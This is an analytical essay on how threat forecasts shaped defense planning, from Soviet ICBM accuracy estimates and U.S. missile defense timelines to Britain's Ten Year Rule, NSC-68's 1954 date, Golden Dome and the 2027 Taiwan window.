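From the late 1960s, American planners feared that Soviet missiles would become able to destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. In June 1969 the analysts drafting an estimate judged that the latest version of the SS-9, a large Soviet ICBM, did not carry MIRVs. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, had just said publicly that it did, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked the CIA's director to reconsider. The analysts changed their wording but kept the finding, and within a year or so all the agencies accepted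 it.

When the Soviets did deploy MIRVs, the threat date came to depend mainly on accuracy. Suppose half of all warheads land within a distance *c* of the target and a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *r*. A standard approximation gives the chance that one warhead destroys the silo as

*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²).

In a hypothetical case, *r* is 250 m and the Soviets aim two warheads at each of 1,000 American silos. If *c* is 300 m, about 380 missiles survive. If *c* is 200 m, only about 115 do. Overestimating Soviet accuracy by 100 m can therefore reduce the predicted number of surviving missiles by more than two-thirds.

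American analysts underestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the early 1970s. After tests of improved SS-18 and SS-19 missiles in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected, they overestimated accuracy instead, and they did not discover this mistake until 1983. Garthoff's account shows that the date when they expected Minuteman missiles to be in high danger moved with each reassessment.

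| Date of estimate | Forecast of high danger to Minuteman |
|---|---|
| January 1974 | by 1982 |
| November 1974 | 1981–85 |
| 1978 | 1980–81 |
| 1984–85 | early 1990s |

The 1978 forecast created the fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when a Soviet first strike might succeed. Two years earlier, the CIA's reviewers had warned that analysts tended to expect high Soviet accuracy too soon. The new error came from reading too much into real tests, not from Team B's arguments, though it brought the official view closer to Team B's.

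The United States planned to respond with the MX, a large ICBM with ten warheads. President Carter approved its full development in 1979 and wanted to move 200 of the missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviets would not know which shelters to attack. President Reagan canceled the shelter plan in 1981. In 1983 a commission led by Brent Scowcroft recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, and Congress later limited the number to 50.

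The first MX missiles entered service in December 1986, at least five years after the threat date forecast in 1978. If that forecast was right, they would have been too late to prevent the predicted vulnerability. A later forecast moved the threat date to the early 1990s, several years after the missiles arrived. Under either forecast, an MX in an old silo was about as easy to hit as the Minuteman it replaced.

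Scowcroft's commission still used the older, more alarming estimates of Soviet missile accuracy, but it did not conclude that the American deterrent was in danger. Even if the Soviets could destroy most of the American missile silos, the United States would still have its submarines and bombers. Analysts had made the same point in the January 1974 estimate. Politicians who spoke of a "window of vulnerability" often treated a threat to one part of the deterrent as a threat to all of it.

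### The CIA's review of April 1989

The CIA's Directorate of Intelligence reviewed the record again in April 1989, this time concentrating on Soviet missiles and bombers able to reach the United States. It compared the annual estimates with the forces the Soviets had deployed. Of 17 weapons forecast to reach initial operational capability since 1970, ten arrived later than forecast, six about on time, and one early. A new heavy bomber expected in 1978 did not appear until 1988.

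Analysts also overestimated how quickly the Soviets would replace old weapons. In 1975 they forecast that more than 90 percent of Soviet missiles and bombers would be new by 1985, but the actual figure was under 60 percent. Every estimate from 1974 through 1986 had this error. It was present even in the projections based on a low level of Soviet effort, so a planner who chose the bottom of the range would still have overestimated the pace of replacement.

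The reviewers, whose summary Garthoff reprints, gave three reasons for the early dates. Analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military needed, the Soviets had slowed some programs to comply with arms control limits, and other programs had run into expensive technical trouble. After underestimating the rapid deployments of the late 1960s, analysts had also taken them as a guide to later ones, but the Soviets never built at that pace again.

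From 1970 to 1977, the actual number of Soviet warheads fell within the forecast ranges, but in the middle of the decade this was partly luck. Analysts expected submarine missiles to carry about half as many warheads as they did, but also expected the Soviets to deploy new missiles much faster than they did, and the two errors canceled out in the total. A planner designing defenses against submarine missiles would have been misled even though the overall forecast was right. From 1978 through 1985, even the lowest forecasts were too high.

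The reviewers recommended that the agencies check each new projection against all those of the previous ten years, because small annual adjustments can hide a long-running error. They also wanted the high and low projections to represent specific political, economic or military developments instead of different levels of Soviet effort. Analysts had given too little weight to economic trouble, among other factors. In 1985 they forecast that the Soviets would replace almost all their ICBMs within ten years, but more than a third of the way through that period, only about 10 percent were new. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, four years before the forecast period ended.

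## How did missile forecasts set the timetable for American missile defense?

After the Soviet Union broke up, Congress and the Pentagon turned to a smaller danger, that North Korea, Iran or Iraq might acquire a handful of ICBMs. None of the three had one yet, so how soon the United States needed a national missile defense depended largely on when the first would appear. Official forecasts of that date, made between 1995 and 1999, ranged from after 2010 to the same year as the forecast.

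### Fifteen years without a new ICBM

The latest of these dates came from the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years*, an NIE of November 1995. Analysts judged that no country other than the five declared nuclear powers would build or buy a ballistic missile able to reach Canada or the 48 contiguous states within 15 years. They also said they would probably detect a homegrown program "many years before deployment", a claim that the Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* attacked.

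Republicans in Congress wanted a missile defense in place by 2003, and in December 1995 President Clinton vetoed a defense bill that would have required one. Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said a year later that some in the administration had used the intelligence estimate as a reason to delay missile defense.

GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) criticized the analysts for wording their main judgment as a certainty while admitting to substantial uncertainties and gaps in their information. GAO also had to work out the forecast's main assumptions itself. The analysts had assumed that no country with ICBMs would sell one, that an international agreement to restrict missile exports would keep working, and that a new ICBM would need about five years of flight tests. If one of these assumptions failed, the threat could arrive years sooner, but the analysts did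 not explore that possibility.

Congress also ordered an outside review, chaired by former CIA director Robert Gates. The CIA's *Independent Panel Review of "Emerging Missile Threats to North America"* (1996) found no evidence that politics had shaped the analysts' views. The panel did call the estimate "politically naive", because senior managers had let their staff rush out a thin paper on a subject bound to be controversial. It also thought it "foolish from every possible perspective" to have paid so little attention to Alaska and Hawaii.

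It also found that the analysts had reasoned inconsistently. They had paid little attention to why a country might want an ICBM, because they thought none could build one soon. But they accepted that a country could fire cruise missiles from a ship off the American coast, and dismissed that danger because they saw no motive for it. The panel wanted a standing "red team" to look for ways a missile threat could arise that the agencies had not considered.

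Even so, the panel thought the analysts had a stronger case than they had presented. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs, and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher. No country had ever developed a multistage long-range missile without testing it, and test programs nearly always lasted several years. The panel concluded that a homegrown ICBM threat from a developing country was unlikely before 2010, even with foreign help.

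Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, disagreed that politics had played no part. He argued in *Letter from Weldon to Gates* that the estimate's faulty framework was itself a sign of politicization. But the estimate's scope had shifted several times during drafting, and carelessness could explain the result just as well.

### The "3+3" plan

In 1996 the administration adopted a plan that suited a distant and uncertain threat date. The Pentagon would spend three years developing a defense against a small attack, then test the whole system in 1999. According to GAO, officials would review in fiscal 2000 whether the technology worked and whether the threat justified deployment. If they approved deployment, the first interceptors would be ready about three years later, in 2003. If not, engineers would keep improving the design, and deployment would still take three years from any later decision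 to proceed. McNamara had proposed a similar approach for decoys in the 1960s.

This plan works only if the United States has at least three years of warning. Analysts in 1995 had forecast many years of warning, so by their estimate the country could safely wait.

### Five years from a decision

In July 1998 the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, nine former officials and experts under Donald Rumsfeld, rejected that promise. It concluded unanimously that North Korea or Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The U.S. government might not know about the decision for several of those years. If a country bought a finished missile or launched a shorter-range one from a ship, there might be "little or no warning."

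Suppose American intelligence discovered a five-year missile program three years after it began. The missile would be ready in two years, so a defense with a three-year lead time would arrive a year late. With no warning, the defense would arrive three years late. The commission could therefore undermine the 3+3 plan by showing that the warning might be shorter than three years, without showing that a missile was coming soon.

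The commissioners expected faster and quieter programs for three main reasons. New missile powers did not need the accuracy, reliability or numbers that the superpowers had wanted. They could get extensive foreign help, and they had become better at hiding their work. The best evidence for short warning was North Korea's No Dong, a missile with a 1,300 km range. It had reportedly been tested only once, in 1993, and the commissioners judged that North Korea had then deployed it long before the US government noticed.

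The five-year figure was less solid. The commissioners first applied it to the ability to do major destruction, then later in the same summary to the first flight of a long-range missile. The Gates panel's history of test programs suggested that those events could be years apart unless a country was willing to rely on a missile it had barely tested. Keeny (1998), in *The New Missile 'Threat' Gap*, compared the resulting alarm to the missile gap and noted that supporters of immediate deployment were presenting the report as proof of a clear danger.

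On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched the Taepo Dong-1, the rocket with the unexpected third stage. That stage failed, and its small satellite never reached orbit. But the launch showed that North Korea could separate stages in flight, which an ICBM must do, and it made the commission's warning look timely.

The September 1999 NIE moved much closer to the commission's view, giving prominence to what countries "could" do. According to the summary reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ballistic Missiles* (2000), most analysts thought North Korea would probably test its larger Taepo Dong-2 before the end of 1999, only months away, unless it held back for political reasons.

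Some of the new alarm came from changes in method. The earlier reports had looked ahead to 2010, but Walpole told senators that his team had looked ahead to 2015 and so included "five important years for development" (USINFO, 2000). Forecasters also began dating a threat from its first flight test instead of its deployment, while the Pentagon still dated its own defense from initial operational capability, so there seemed to be less time to spare.

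The summary's first point about North Korea was that it could turn the Taepo Dong-1 into an ICBM with a light payload. Heat shielding and structure would take up about two-thirds of that payload, leaving too little for an early nuclear weapon. Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, reports in *Rumsfeld Reprise* that critics called the imagined weapon the "golf ball of death". His old bureau was the only agency to dissent publicly from the gloomier view. In February 2001 it told the Senate that North Korea was the only country that might threaten the US homeland with ballistic missiles that decade, and only if it resumed long-range tests.

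### From a threat date to "as soon as possible"

The National Missile Defense Act, which Clinton signed in July 1999, made it national policy to deploy an effective defense against a limited attack "as soon as is technologically possible". The timetable now depended only on the lead time, not on the forecast date of the threat. The Senate passed its version by 97 votes to 3.

Clinton still claimed some discretion. International Information Programs, a State Department news service, listed four criteria for his decision in 2000: the threat, the cost, the technology and the effect on arms control. The technology was the weakest of the four. The system was meant to destroy a warhead in space by ramming it with a "kill vehicle", a small guided craft released from an interceptor rocket. According to GAO, the Pentagon told Congress in October 1999 that it had shortened the schedule by at least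 four years because of the missile threat. General Ronald Kadish, who headed the program, called it "high risk".

Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, sat on Rumsfeld's commission, which thought the warning time dangerously short. In February 1998, a panel he led had described the Pentagon's missile defense testing as a "rush to failure". If both findings were right, the threat might arrive soon, but hurrying to build a defense would probably produce a worse one.

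The kill vehicle hit its target in an October 1999 test but missed in January and July 2000. That September, President Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor. President Bush wanted to deploy, and in December 2001 he gave notice that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty that banned nationwide missile defenses. The Pentagon also stopped waiting for a complete design. In July 2001 it planned to develop layers of defense and deploy them incrementally, according to International Information Programs. In December 2002, six days after another failed test, Bush ordered the first interceptors into service by 2004. By the end of 2004, eight were in silos in Alaska and California.

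### The slack under each forecast

The table compares each threat date with the 3+3 plan's target, taken as the end of 2003, and with the first deployment at the end of 2004. The commission's threat date is calculated as if North Korea made its decision on the day the report came out.

| Forecast or event | Threat date | Slack, 3+3 plan | Slack, actual deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 NIE | after November 2010 | at least 7 years | at least 6 years |
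| Rumsfeld Commission, North Korea | July 2003 | −0.5 years | −1.5 years |
| 1999 NIE, probable Taepo Dong-2 test | by end of 1999 | −4 years | −5 years |
| 1999 NIE, when Iran could test an ICBM | from 2006 | 2 years | 1 year |
| First North Korean ICBM test | July 2017 | 13.5 years | 12.5 years |
| First Iranian ICBM test | none by March 2026 | over 22 years | over 21 years |

The much-criticized 1995 estimate was right, with more than six years to spare. Its omission of Alaska and Hawaii did not affect the result, because no new country had a working ICBM of any kind before 2010. GAO's criticism still stands, because an analyst who calls an 85 percent chance a certainty will usually be right but will still mislead a planner who needs to know how much to spend on protection against the other 15 percent.

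The commission's forecast is harder to judge because it dated the threat from a decision that outsiders could not see. When Thielmann checked the report in 2003, none of the new missile powers had tested a missile with a range of even 3,000 km. He concluded that the commissioners had been wrong about these countries' intentions, their speed, or both. A defender could reply that North Korea announced a pause in long-range tests in 1999 and kept to it until 2006. A defender could also count from December 2011, when Kim Jong Un took power. The first ICBM test came five and a half years after that, close to the commission's figure.

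But anyone free to choose the starting date can make a five-year forecast fit almost any outcome. The Taepo Dong-2 is a fairer test, because the commissioners wrote that North Korea was already working hard on it in 1998. Five years was too short for that technology. The missile first flew in July 2006 and failed within a minute. The rocket family did not put a satellite into orbit until December 2012, and the ICBMs of 2017 were a different design with a new engine.

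In July 2017, according to press reports at the time, the Defense Intelligence Agency changed its forecast of when North Korea would have a reliable nuclear ICBM from 2020 to 2018. Analysts had watched North Korea's missile program for decades, but the speed of its final progress still surprised them.

### Protection or an immature system?

The case for early fielding starts from what officials knew in 2002. The commission's forecast left almost no time to spare, and the Taepo Dong-1 had already surprised analysts. A few unreliable interceptors might stop a missile that would otherwise get through. The Pentagon could switch its system from testing to operations in June 2006, when a Taepo Dong-2 was on its launch pad.

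Early fielding also shortened later lead times. In March 2013, after a North Korean satellite launch and nuclear test, the Pentagon decided to increase the force from 30 interceptors to 44. It finished adding those 14 in November 2017, after four years and eight months, whereas the original program had taken eight years to produce its first eight interceptors.

The opposing case rests on the test record. In December 2004 and February 2005, as the Pentagon was putting the system into service, the test interceptors failed to leave their silos. An interceptor of the deployed type first hit a target in September 2006. The Missile Defense Agency then began installing a newer kill vehicle before it had passed an intercept test. The new version missed twice in 2010 and first hit a target in June 2014. Between October 1999 and December 2023, the program's interceptors hit their targets in 12 of about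 20 attempts, all under conditions the testers had planned.

A commander can fire several interceptors at one warhead. If each has a 60 percent chance of a hit and the failures are independent, four of them give

1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 97%.

But the failures may not be independent. If four kill vehicles share a design fault, as the newer ones did in 2010, all four may miss. Firing four at each warhead would also use up 44 interceptors on 11 warheads.

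How early the United States had its missile defense ready depends on what counts as delivery. The first interceptors were in silos twelve and a half years before North Korea's first ICBM test. But the Pentagon did not try to intercept a target with the speed of an ICBM until 30 May 2017, five weeks before the North Korean test. That attempt succeeded, so by this measure the defense was ready just in time, and only because the threat came so late.

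A first deployment of eight interceptors was a reasonable hedge given the evidence in 2002, but buying dozens before the deployed design had a record of hitting targets was much harder to justify. The agency had to repair or replace equipment it had already installed, and no North Korean missile in those years required the larger force. A slower program with more testing might well have produced a better defense by 2017, although nobody in 2002 could have known they had that long.

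### The European system and Iran

Forecasts about Iran set a second timetable. In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, to be ready in the early 2010s. American intelligence agencies thought Iran could have an ICBM by 2015, so the defense would be ready before the threat if the project stayed on schedule.

President Obama canceled the plan in September 2009 on the advice of Robert Gates, his secretary of defense, who had chaired the 1996 review. New intelligence suggested that Iran was developing short- and medium-range missiles faster than analysts had expected, and an ICBM more slowly. The administration replaced the plan with one that had four phases, each aimed at a longer-range threat than the last.

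| Phase | Planned date | Main target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011 | short- and medium-range missiles | ships and a radar in Turkey began work on time |
| 2 | 2015 | the same, over a wider area | the site in Romania entered service in May 2016 |
| 3 | 2018 | intermediate-range missiles | NATO declared the site in Poland ready in July 2024 |
| 4 | 2020 | ICBMs | canceled in March 2013 |

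Phase 4 depended on a new interceptor, the SM-3 Block IIB, which never got beyond early design. Congress cut its funding, and the planned date slipped to at least 2022. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel canceled it and moved money to the 14 extra interceptors in Alaska, because those would protect the United States from either Iran or North Korea, and the North Korean threat looked nearer.

Iran had still not tested an ICBM in March 2026, so the cancellation had not left the United States less protected by then. Phasing helped because each stage could respond to a separate threat, and the Pentagon could drop the last one without giving up the others. Phasing did not prevent construction delays, which made the Polish site six years late.

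### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a far larger defense, now called Golden Dome, against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary. CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America* supports the change, arguing that the existing system was built for limited and mostly ballistic attacks, while adversaries now have a much wider mix of weapons.

Trump chose a design on 20 May 2025, put the cost at about $175 billion, and said the system would be fully operational before his term ended in January 2029. PISM, a Polish research institute, pointed out that no NIE on the missile threat had come before the decision. The public evidence was a one-page chart that the Defense Intelligence Agency (2025) had released a week earlier. PISM suspected that the administration wanted to avoid a debate, which is hard to prove, but the chart does lack the probabilities,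 stated assumptions and dissents that GAO had looked for in the 1995 estimate.

Its figures for each country in 2025 and 2035 are as follows.

| Missile type | China | Russia | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 400 to 700 | 350 to 400 | 10 or fewer to 50 | none to 60 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 72 to at least 132 | 192 to 192 | – | – |
| Hypersonic missiles | 600 to 4,000 | 200–300 to 1,000 | – | – |
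| Land-attack cruise missiles | 1,000 to 5,000 | 300–600 to 5,000 | – | – |

In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) projected that missile threats to the homeland would grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035. It did not explain what it was counting, but the chart's rows add up to between 3,100 and 3,500 in 2025 and about 16,500 in 2035, so the projection and the chart almost certainly use the same or very similar figures.

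If so, 15,000 of the missiles expected in 2035 are cruise and hypersonic missiles, and about 1,500 are ballistic missiles. Ballistic missiles account for only about 500 of the expected increase of about 13,000, yet the Defense Intelligence Agency expects them to remain the main threat to the homeland.

The totals also include many weapons that could not reach the United States from where their owners normally keep them, so "more than 16,000 missiles" describes the size of foreign arsenals much better than the size of an attack. The chart gives approximate inventories for every type except submarine missiles. It lists 600 hypersonic missiles for China, but the agency says only that China "may have deployed" a conventional glide weapon able to reach Alaska. It also counts all cruise missiles, although many would need a ship, submarine or aircraft to carry them within range.

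The agency wrote that Iran could develop a militarily viable ICBM by 2035 if it decided to, but its table presented this possibility as a figure of 60 missiles. The March 2026 assessment kept the 2035 date but described Iran's rocket program as it had been before Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran that began in February.

The 2029 deadline doesn't follow from any of these projections. The United States already faces hundreds of Chinese and Russian ICBMs, so a defense against those has no future threat date to beat. Trump's schedule allows four years from the order of January 2025, which would leave six years to spare before the additional missiles projected for 2035. A program that took eight years, as the first interceptors did, would leave two years. One that took 12 years, the average for a major weapon, would be two years late. Golden Dome is more complicated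 than the first interceptors or an average major weapon because it includes interceptors in orbit, which no country has deployed.

The number of missiles may be a bigger problem than the date. The United States had 44 interceptors in 2017. At four interceptors per warhead, it would need 200 to counter North Korea's projected 50 ICBMs, even if each missile carried a single warhead and no decoys.

Adversaries can also change their plans in response, and the analysts of 1999 expected them to build larger forces and countermeasures. Adams, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in 2026 that adversaries were trying to undermine Golden Dome's development and were probably working on ways to defeat it. North Korea had displayed a new solid-fuel ICBM the previous October, and he thought it intended to use the missile against American defenses. The agency's chart gives one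 figure for each arsenal in 2035, with no indication of whether the figures are based on the United States building Golden Dome.

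## What happens when forces are planned around a single year?

Golden Dome's 2029 deadline comes from the end of a presidential term. More often, governments have based a planning date on a forecast of war and arranged their budgets, factories and forces around it. In the 1920s Britain assumed that a major war was at least ten years away. In 1950 American officials picked 1954 as the year by which the Soviet Union would be able to cripple the United States. In the 2020s many people in Washington planned for a Chinese attack on Taiwan by 2027.

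### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the empire would not fight a great war for ten years. Ministers changed the wording several times. From July 1928 the services had to assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years", according to *Introductory*, the opening chapter of Postan's official history of British war production. Winston Churchill, who controlled spending as Chancellor of the Exchequer, had pressed for the 1928 wording.

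The 1928 wording removed the deadline. Under the 1919 version, the earliest threat date was August 1929, so the time left to prepare shrank every year. Under the new version, the threat date moved one day later every day, so any program with a lead time under ten years could always wait. The rule also stayed in force until someone persuaded the government to cancel it. In 1931 the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wanted to cancel it, but his foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, succeeded in keeping it.

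The rule was fairly accurate as a forecast. Britain went to war with Germany in September 1939, so the assumption was true from August 1919 to September 1929 and false only for the two and a half years before the cabinet dropped it in March 1932.

### What happened to the arms industry

British defense spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932, but much of that drop came from demobilization after the First World War. The historian John Ferris found that the Ten Year Rule had little effect on the services before 1924. Postan puts spending on arms and military stores at an average of about £23 million a year for the ten years to March 1933, with about £2 million of that going to the army.

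The rule renewed automatically from July 1928 to March 1932. From the last financial year before that period to the last one within it, the navy's spending on arms fell by more than a third, the air force's rose a little, and the army's stayed the same. Prices were also falling, and in *The British military-industrial complex in history*, Edgerton (2008) endorses a 1934 calculation that Britain was spending more on defense in real terms in the early 1930s than in the late 1920s.

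Small orders still hurt the factories. Of the four great armament firms of 1913, only Vickers-Armstrong remained by 1934. The Woolwich Arsenal employed fewer than 7,000 people, compared with 65,000 in 1918. The Air Ministry divided its orders among about 16 aircraft firms to keep them in business, and one of them, Westland, made beer barrels for a time. Shipyards had lost half their workers since the early 1920s, though Postan attributes this to a long slump in the whole industry.

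A shrunken industry makes lead times longer. The British army chose a Czech design for its new light machine gun, the Bren, in 1933, but the first British-made guns did not arrive until the end of 1937. It ordered no modern tanks or anti-tank guns until December 1935, although designs already existed. In 1936 it had 375 tanks, 304 of them officially obsolete, and a year later it was using wooden dummies in place of heavier tanks on maneuvers.

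Other historians think this picture is too bleak, partly because almost any peacetime arms industry looks tiny compared with that of 1918. Edgerton counts at least 84,000 British arms workers before rearmament, and finds that Britain was the largest arms exporter outside its own empire from 1929 to 1931. Packard (2009), in *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, finds that reorganization left fewer but more modern firms and a comparatively efficient base for expansion. The historian George Peden, quoted in Prospect's *Myths of appeasement*, thinks it would be hard to show that Britain was worse placed than Germany in 1932.

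### Was the rule or the delay to blame?

When the cabinet cancelled the rule, it warned the services that this was not permission to spend more during the Depression. In November 1933, a committee began to examine the gaps in Britain's forces. Gibbs explains in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament policy, that ministers kept trying to complete plans left over from the 1920s until July 1935, although the rise of Germany had already made those plans obsolete. They did not approve programs designed for the new danger until early 1936.

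The delay after the rule ended therefore lasted almost four years, longer than the two and a half years in which the rule's forecast had been false. Even then, rearmament was slow. Postan's next chapter, *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, reports that as late as autumn 1937 a minister reminded the chiefs of staff that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade. The Royal Air Force's main program, Scheme F, called for more than 8,000 aircraft in three years. After two years the air force had received 4,500, about 3,000 of them ordered under earlier plans.

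On timing alone, the delay did more harm than the rule, but the two are hard to separate. Gibbs attributes the unfinished plans of 1933 partly to the rule, partly to the hopeful view of foreign affairs that had made it acceptable, and partly to lack of money. That view outlasted the rule, and because the industry was smaller, money spent after 1932 produced weapons more slowly than it might have.

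Britain also had reasons to wait. Ministers feared that heavy military spending would damage the recovering economy, which Britain would need in a long war. In 1934 and 1935, engineers were still designing modern aircraft such as the Spitfire, so a faster program would have filled the squadrons with planes that were about to become obsolete. The risk of obsolescence is a good argument against buying aircraft early, but not against building factories and training workers, which Britain needed whichever aircraft it chose.

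### How American officials arrived at 1954

NSC-68, the secret policy paper of April 1950, gave American planners a much more exact date. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the drafting a few months after the first Soviet atomic test. His group started from a projection of the Soviet bomb stockpile, which *Excerpts from NSC-68* reproduces.

| Date | Projected Soviet bombs |
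|---|---|
| mid-1950 | 10–20 |
| mid-1951 | 25–40 |
| mid-1952 | 45–90 |
| mid-1953 | 70–135 |
| mid-1954 | 200 |

The drafters then estimated how many bombs would reach their targets. In the passage reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*, they assumed that 40 to 60 percent would, and judged that 100 bombs on American targets would seriously damage the country. If *S*(*t*) is the Soviet stockpile at time *t* and *p* is the share delivered, the critical date is the first *t* at which

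*p* × *S*(*t*) ≥ 100.

With *p* at 50 percent, the Soviets would need 200 bombs, which the projection gave them in mid-1954.

The result does not depend much on *p*. The Soviets would need about 167 bombs at 60 percent and 250 at 40 percent. If production continued at about the projected pace, either change would move the date by three to nine months.

The stockpile matters more. The high figure for mid-1953 is almost twice the low one, but the mid-1954 figure, which was used to set the critical date, has no range. A proportionally equal range would have been about 137 to 264 bombs, and the critical date could then have fallen anywhere from the end of 1953 to the middle of 1955.

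The drafters also assumed that the Soviets already had more than enough bombers to deliver their bombs. But the main Soviet bomber of 1950 could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight, and the jet bombers that later frightened American analysts had not yet appeared.

People came to call 1954 the "year of maximum danger", which suggests that the danger would then decline. The calculation doesn't support this, because the Soviets would keep making bombs. The year marked a threshold, and only if American policy stayed the same. The drafters warned of a disaster that might arise in 1954 "on a continuation of our present programs", in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute. The absence of an attack in 1954 therefore doesn't show whether they were right.

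### The buildup and the long haul

Truman did not approve a large buildup until the Korean War, which broke out in June 1950, made it politically possible. Officials then turned NSC-68 into a four-year military program, which fitted the 1954 date. After China entered the war that autumn, they brought the target date for the planned forces forward to mid-1952. Truman declared a national emergency in December. The 1954 date, which was derived from atomic bombs, shaped the plan, but the government funded the buildup because of a war that the planners had not predicted.

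Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953 after promising to reduce the cost of the Cold War. According to the National Park Service, he accepted NSC-68's view of the Soviet threat but feared that a long military buildup would harm the country's democratic values. That April he told reporters that nobody should base a defense on predicting the day of an attack, and that the country needed a level of preparation it could sustain for years. His administration's policy, in a text reprinted by Alpha History, called for a strong economy that could support American forces "over the long pull".

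An invented example shows the logic. Suppose the chance of a major war is 2 percent in every year. The chance of war in any one chosen year is 2 percent, but the chance of at least one war in 20 years is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

If the risk is spread over many years, a force that peaks in one year and then decays leaves the country exposed to most of it. A peak makes more sense if the danger is concentrated in a few years, but NSC-68's own projection pointed to a lasting danger.

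Nitze also wanted American strength to last. *America's Cold Warrior*, a study of his career, describes his worry that the public would see no need for strength once the threat seemed to recede. Naming a year made that problem worse, because if 1954 passed quietly, the public could take it as proof that the danger was over.

Eisenhower's approach worked partly because the surge had come first. American military spending had been about $13 billion a year before the Korean War. It dropped after the war, but only to about $34–38 billion, so he was sustaining a force that the surge had built. He also saved money by relying more on nuclear weapons, which left fewer troops for smaller wars. Planning for the long haul did not stop others from proposing new dates, and before the end of his second term his critics were predicting a Soviet missile lead in the early 1960s.

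### Three meanings of 2027

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that China could try to take control of Taiwan "in the next six years". Fox News reports that people in Washington came to call this period the "Davidson window". In February 2023 William Burns, the CIA's director, said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other.

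| Statement | What it was about | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | when China might try to take Taiwan | by 2027 |
| Burns, 2023 | when Xi wanted his forces to be able to invade | by 2027 |
| US intelligence agencies, March 2026 | whether China's leaders plan to invade | no plan for 2027 and no fixed timeline |

These statements are compatible because an army can be ready for a war that its leaders have not decided to fight. But many people took Burns's statement about readiness as a forecast of invasion. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, points out that the March 2026 assessment contradicts that reading.

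In the same assessment, American analysts judged that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as "extremely challenging" and likely to carry a high risk of failure. The analysts also thought China was still building a force able to seize Taiwan. According to Fox News, the 2024 and 2025 assessments gave no timeline and did not judge whether Beijing intended to use force, so the agencies were not reversing a forecast of their own.

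The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026), however, describes the agencies' finding as an apparent retreat from a Pentagon projection of the previous year. It adds that the public version did not explain the agencies' reasoning and appeared as President Trump was taking a softer line toward China. Both are reasons for caution, but neither is evidence that politics changed the judgment.

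Brent Sadler, a retired Navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, told Fox News that intentions can change almost overnight and that planners should watch what China is building. He is right that planners cannot rely on intentions for long. The agencies wrote only that China does not "currently" plan an invasion in 2027. The U.S. Intelligence Community's annual assessment focuses mainly on threats in the coming year, but someone deciding whether to order a submarine needs a much longer forecast.

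### What Replicator delivered

OODA Loop's *China Isn't Planning to Invade Taiwan in 2027, U.S. Concludes* summarizes how the 2027 date created urgency in Washington and Taipei, which both invested in their arsenals. But the date left little time to develop new weapons. A program that began on the day of Davidson's warning and took the average 12 years would deliver in 2033.

Replicator was an attempt to move much faster. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous drones, cheap enough to lose in battle, within 18 to 24 months. She presented them as a way to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The 24-month deadline fell in August 2025, 16 months before the start of 2027.

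The first deliveries came in May 2024, as FLYING's *DOD Confirms First Batch of Replicator Drone Deliveries* reported. But by the deadline the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones, according to a Congressional Research Service finding cited by Responsible Statecraft. The exact number is classified, but if "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the Pentagon had fielded less than half of its minimum target.

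T. S. Allen, who had run the program until a few months earlier, said that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and that there were "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop (2025). Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reports that Allen thought the goal was on track when he left. The contracted drones still had to be fielded, but the delivery date was set far enough ahead of the threat date that a program finishing a year late would still deliver before 2027.

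Supporters also say that Replicator mattered more as a way to change how the Pentagon buys new technology, according to The Washington Times (2025). They may be right, but Hicks had announced a different goal, and such a change is much harder to measure than the number of drones.

The deadline also influenced which drones the Pentagon chose. Inkstick notes that Replicator used existing legal powers and commercial partners to speed up fielding, rather than running as a traditional acquisition program. One of its main weapons was the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The manufacturer already had a working design, and Aviation Today (2025) reports that the company had delivered hundreds by late August 2025.

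But the Switchblade 600 has a range of only about 40 km, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point. Troops would have to be in Taiwan or on ships close to the fighting to use it against an invasion fleet. A planner with ten years might have chosen a longer-range weapon, but with two years the realistic alternative was probably fewer drones or none.

### When a date is useful

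A target date gives a shared deadline to people who cannot easily coordinate. A manufacturer will not expand a factory because of a vague danger, and an army gains little from having guns ready in 1938 if the ammunition arrives in 1941. Britain learned this after it abandoned the Ten Year Rule. In July 1935 ministers told their military advisers to recommend programs that would make each service as ready as practicable by the end of the 1938–39 financial year. That deadline, March 1939, fell five months before the war began.

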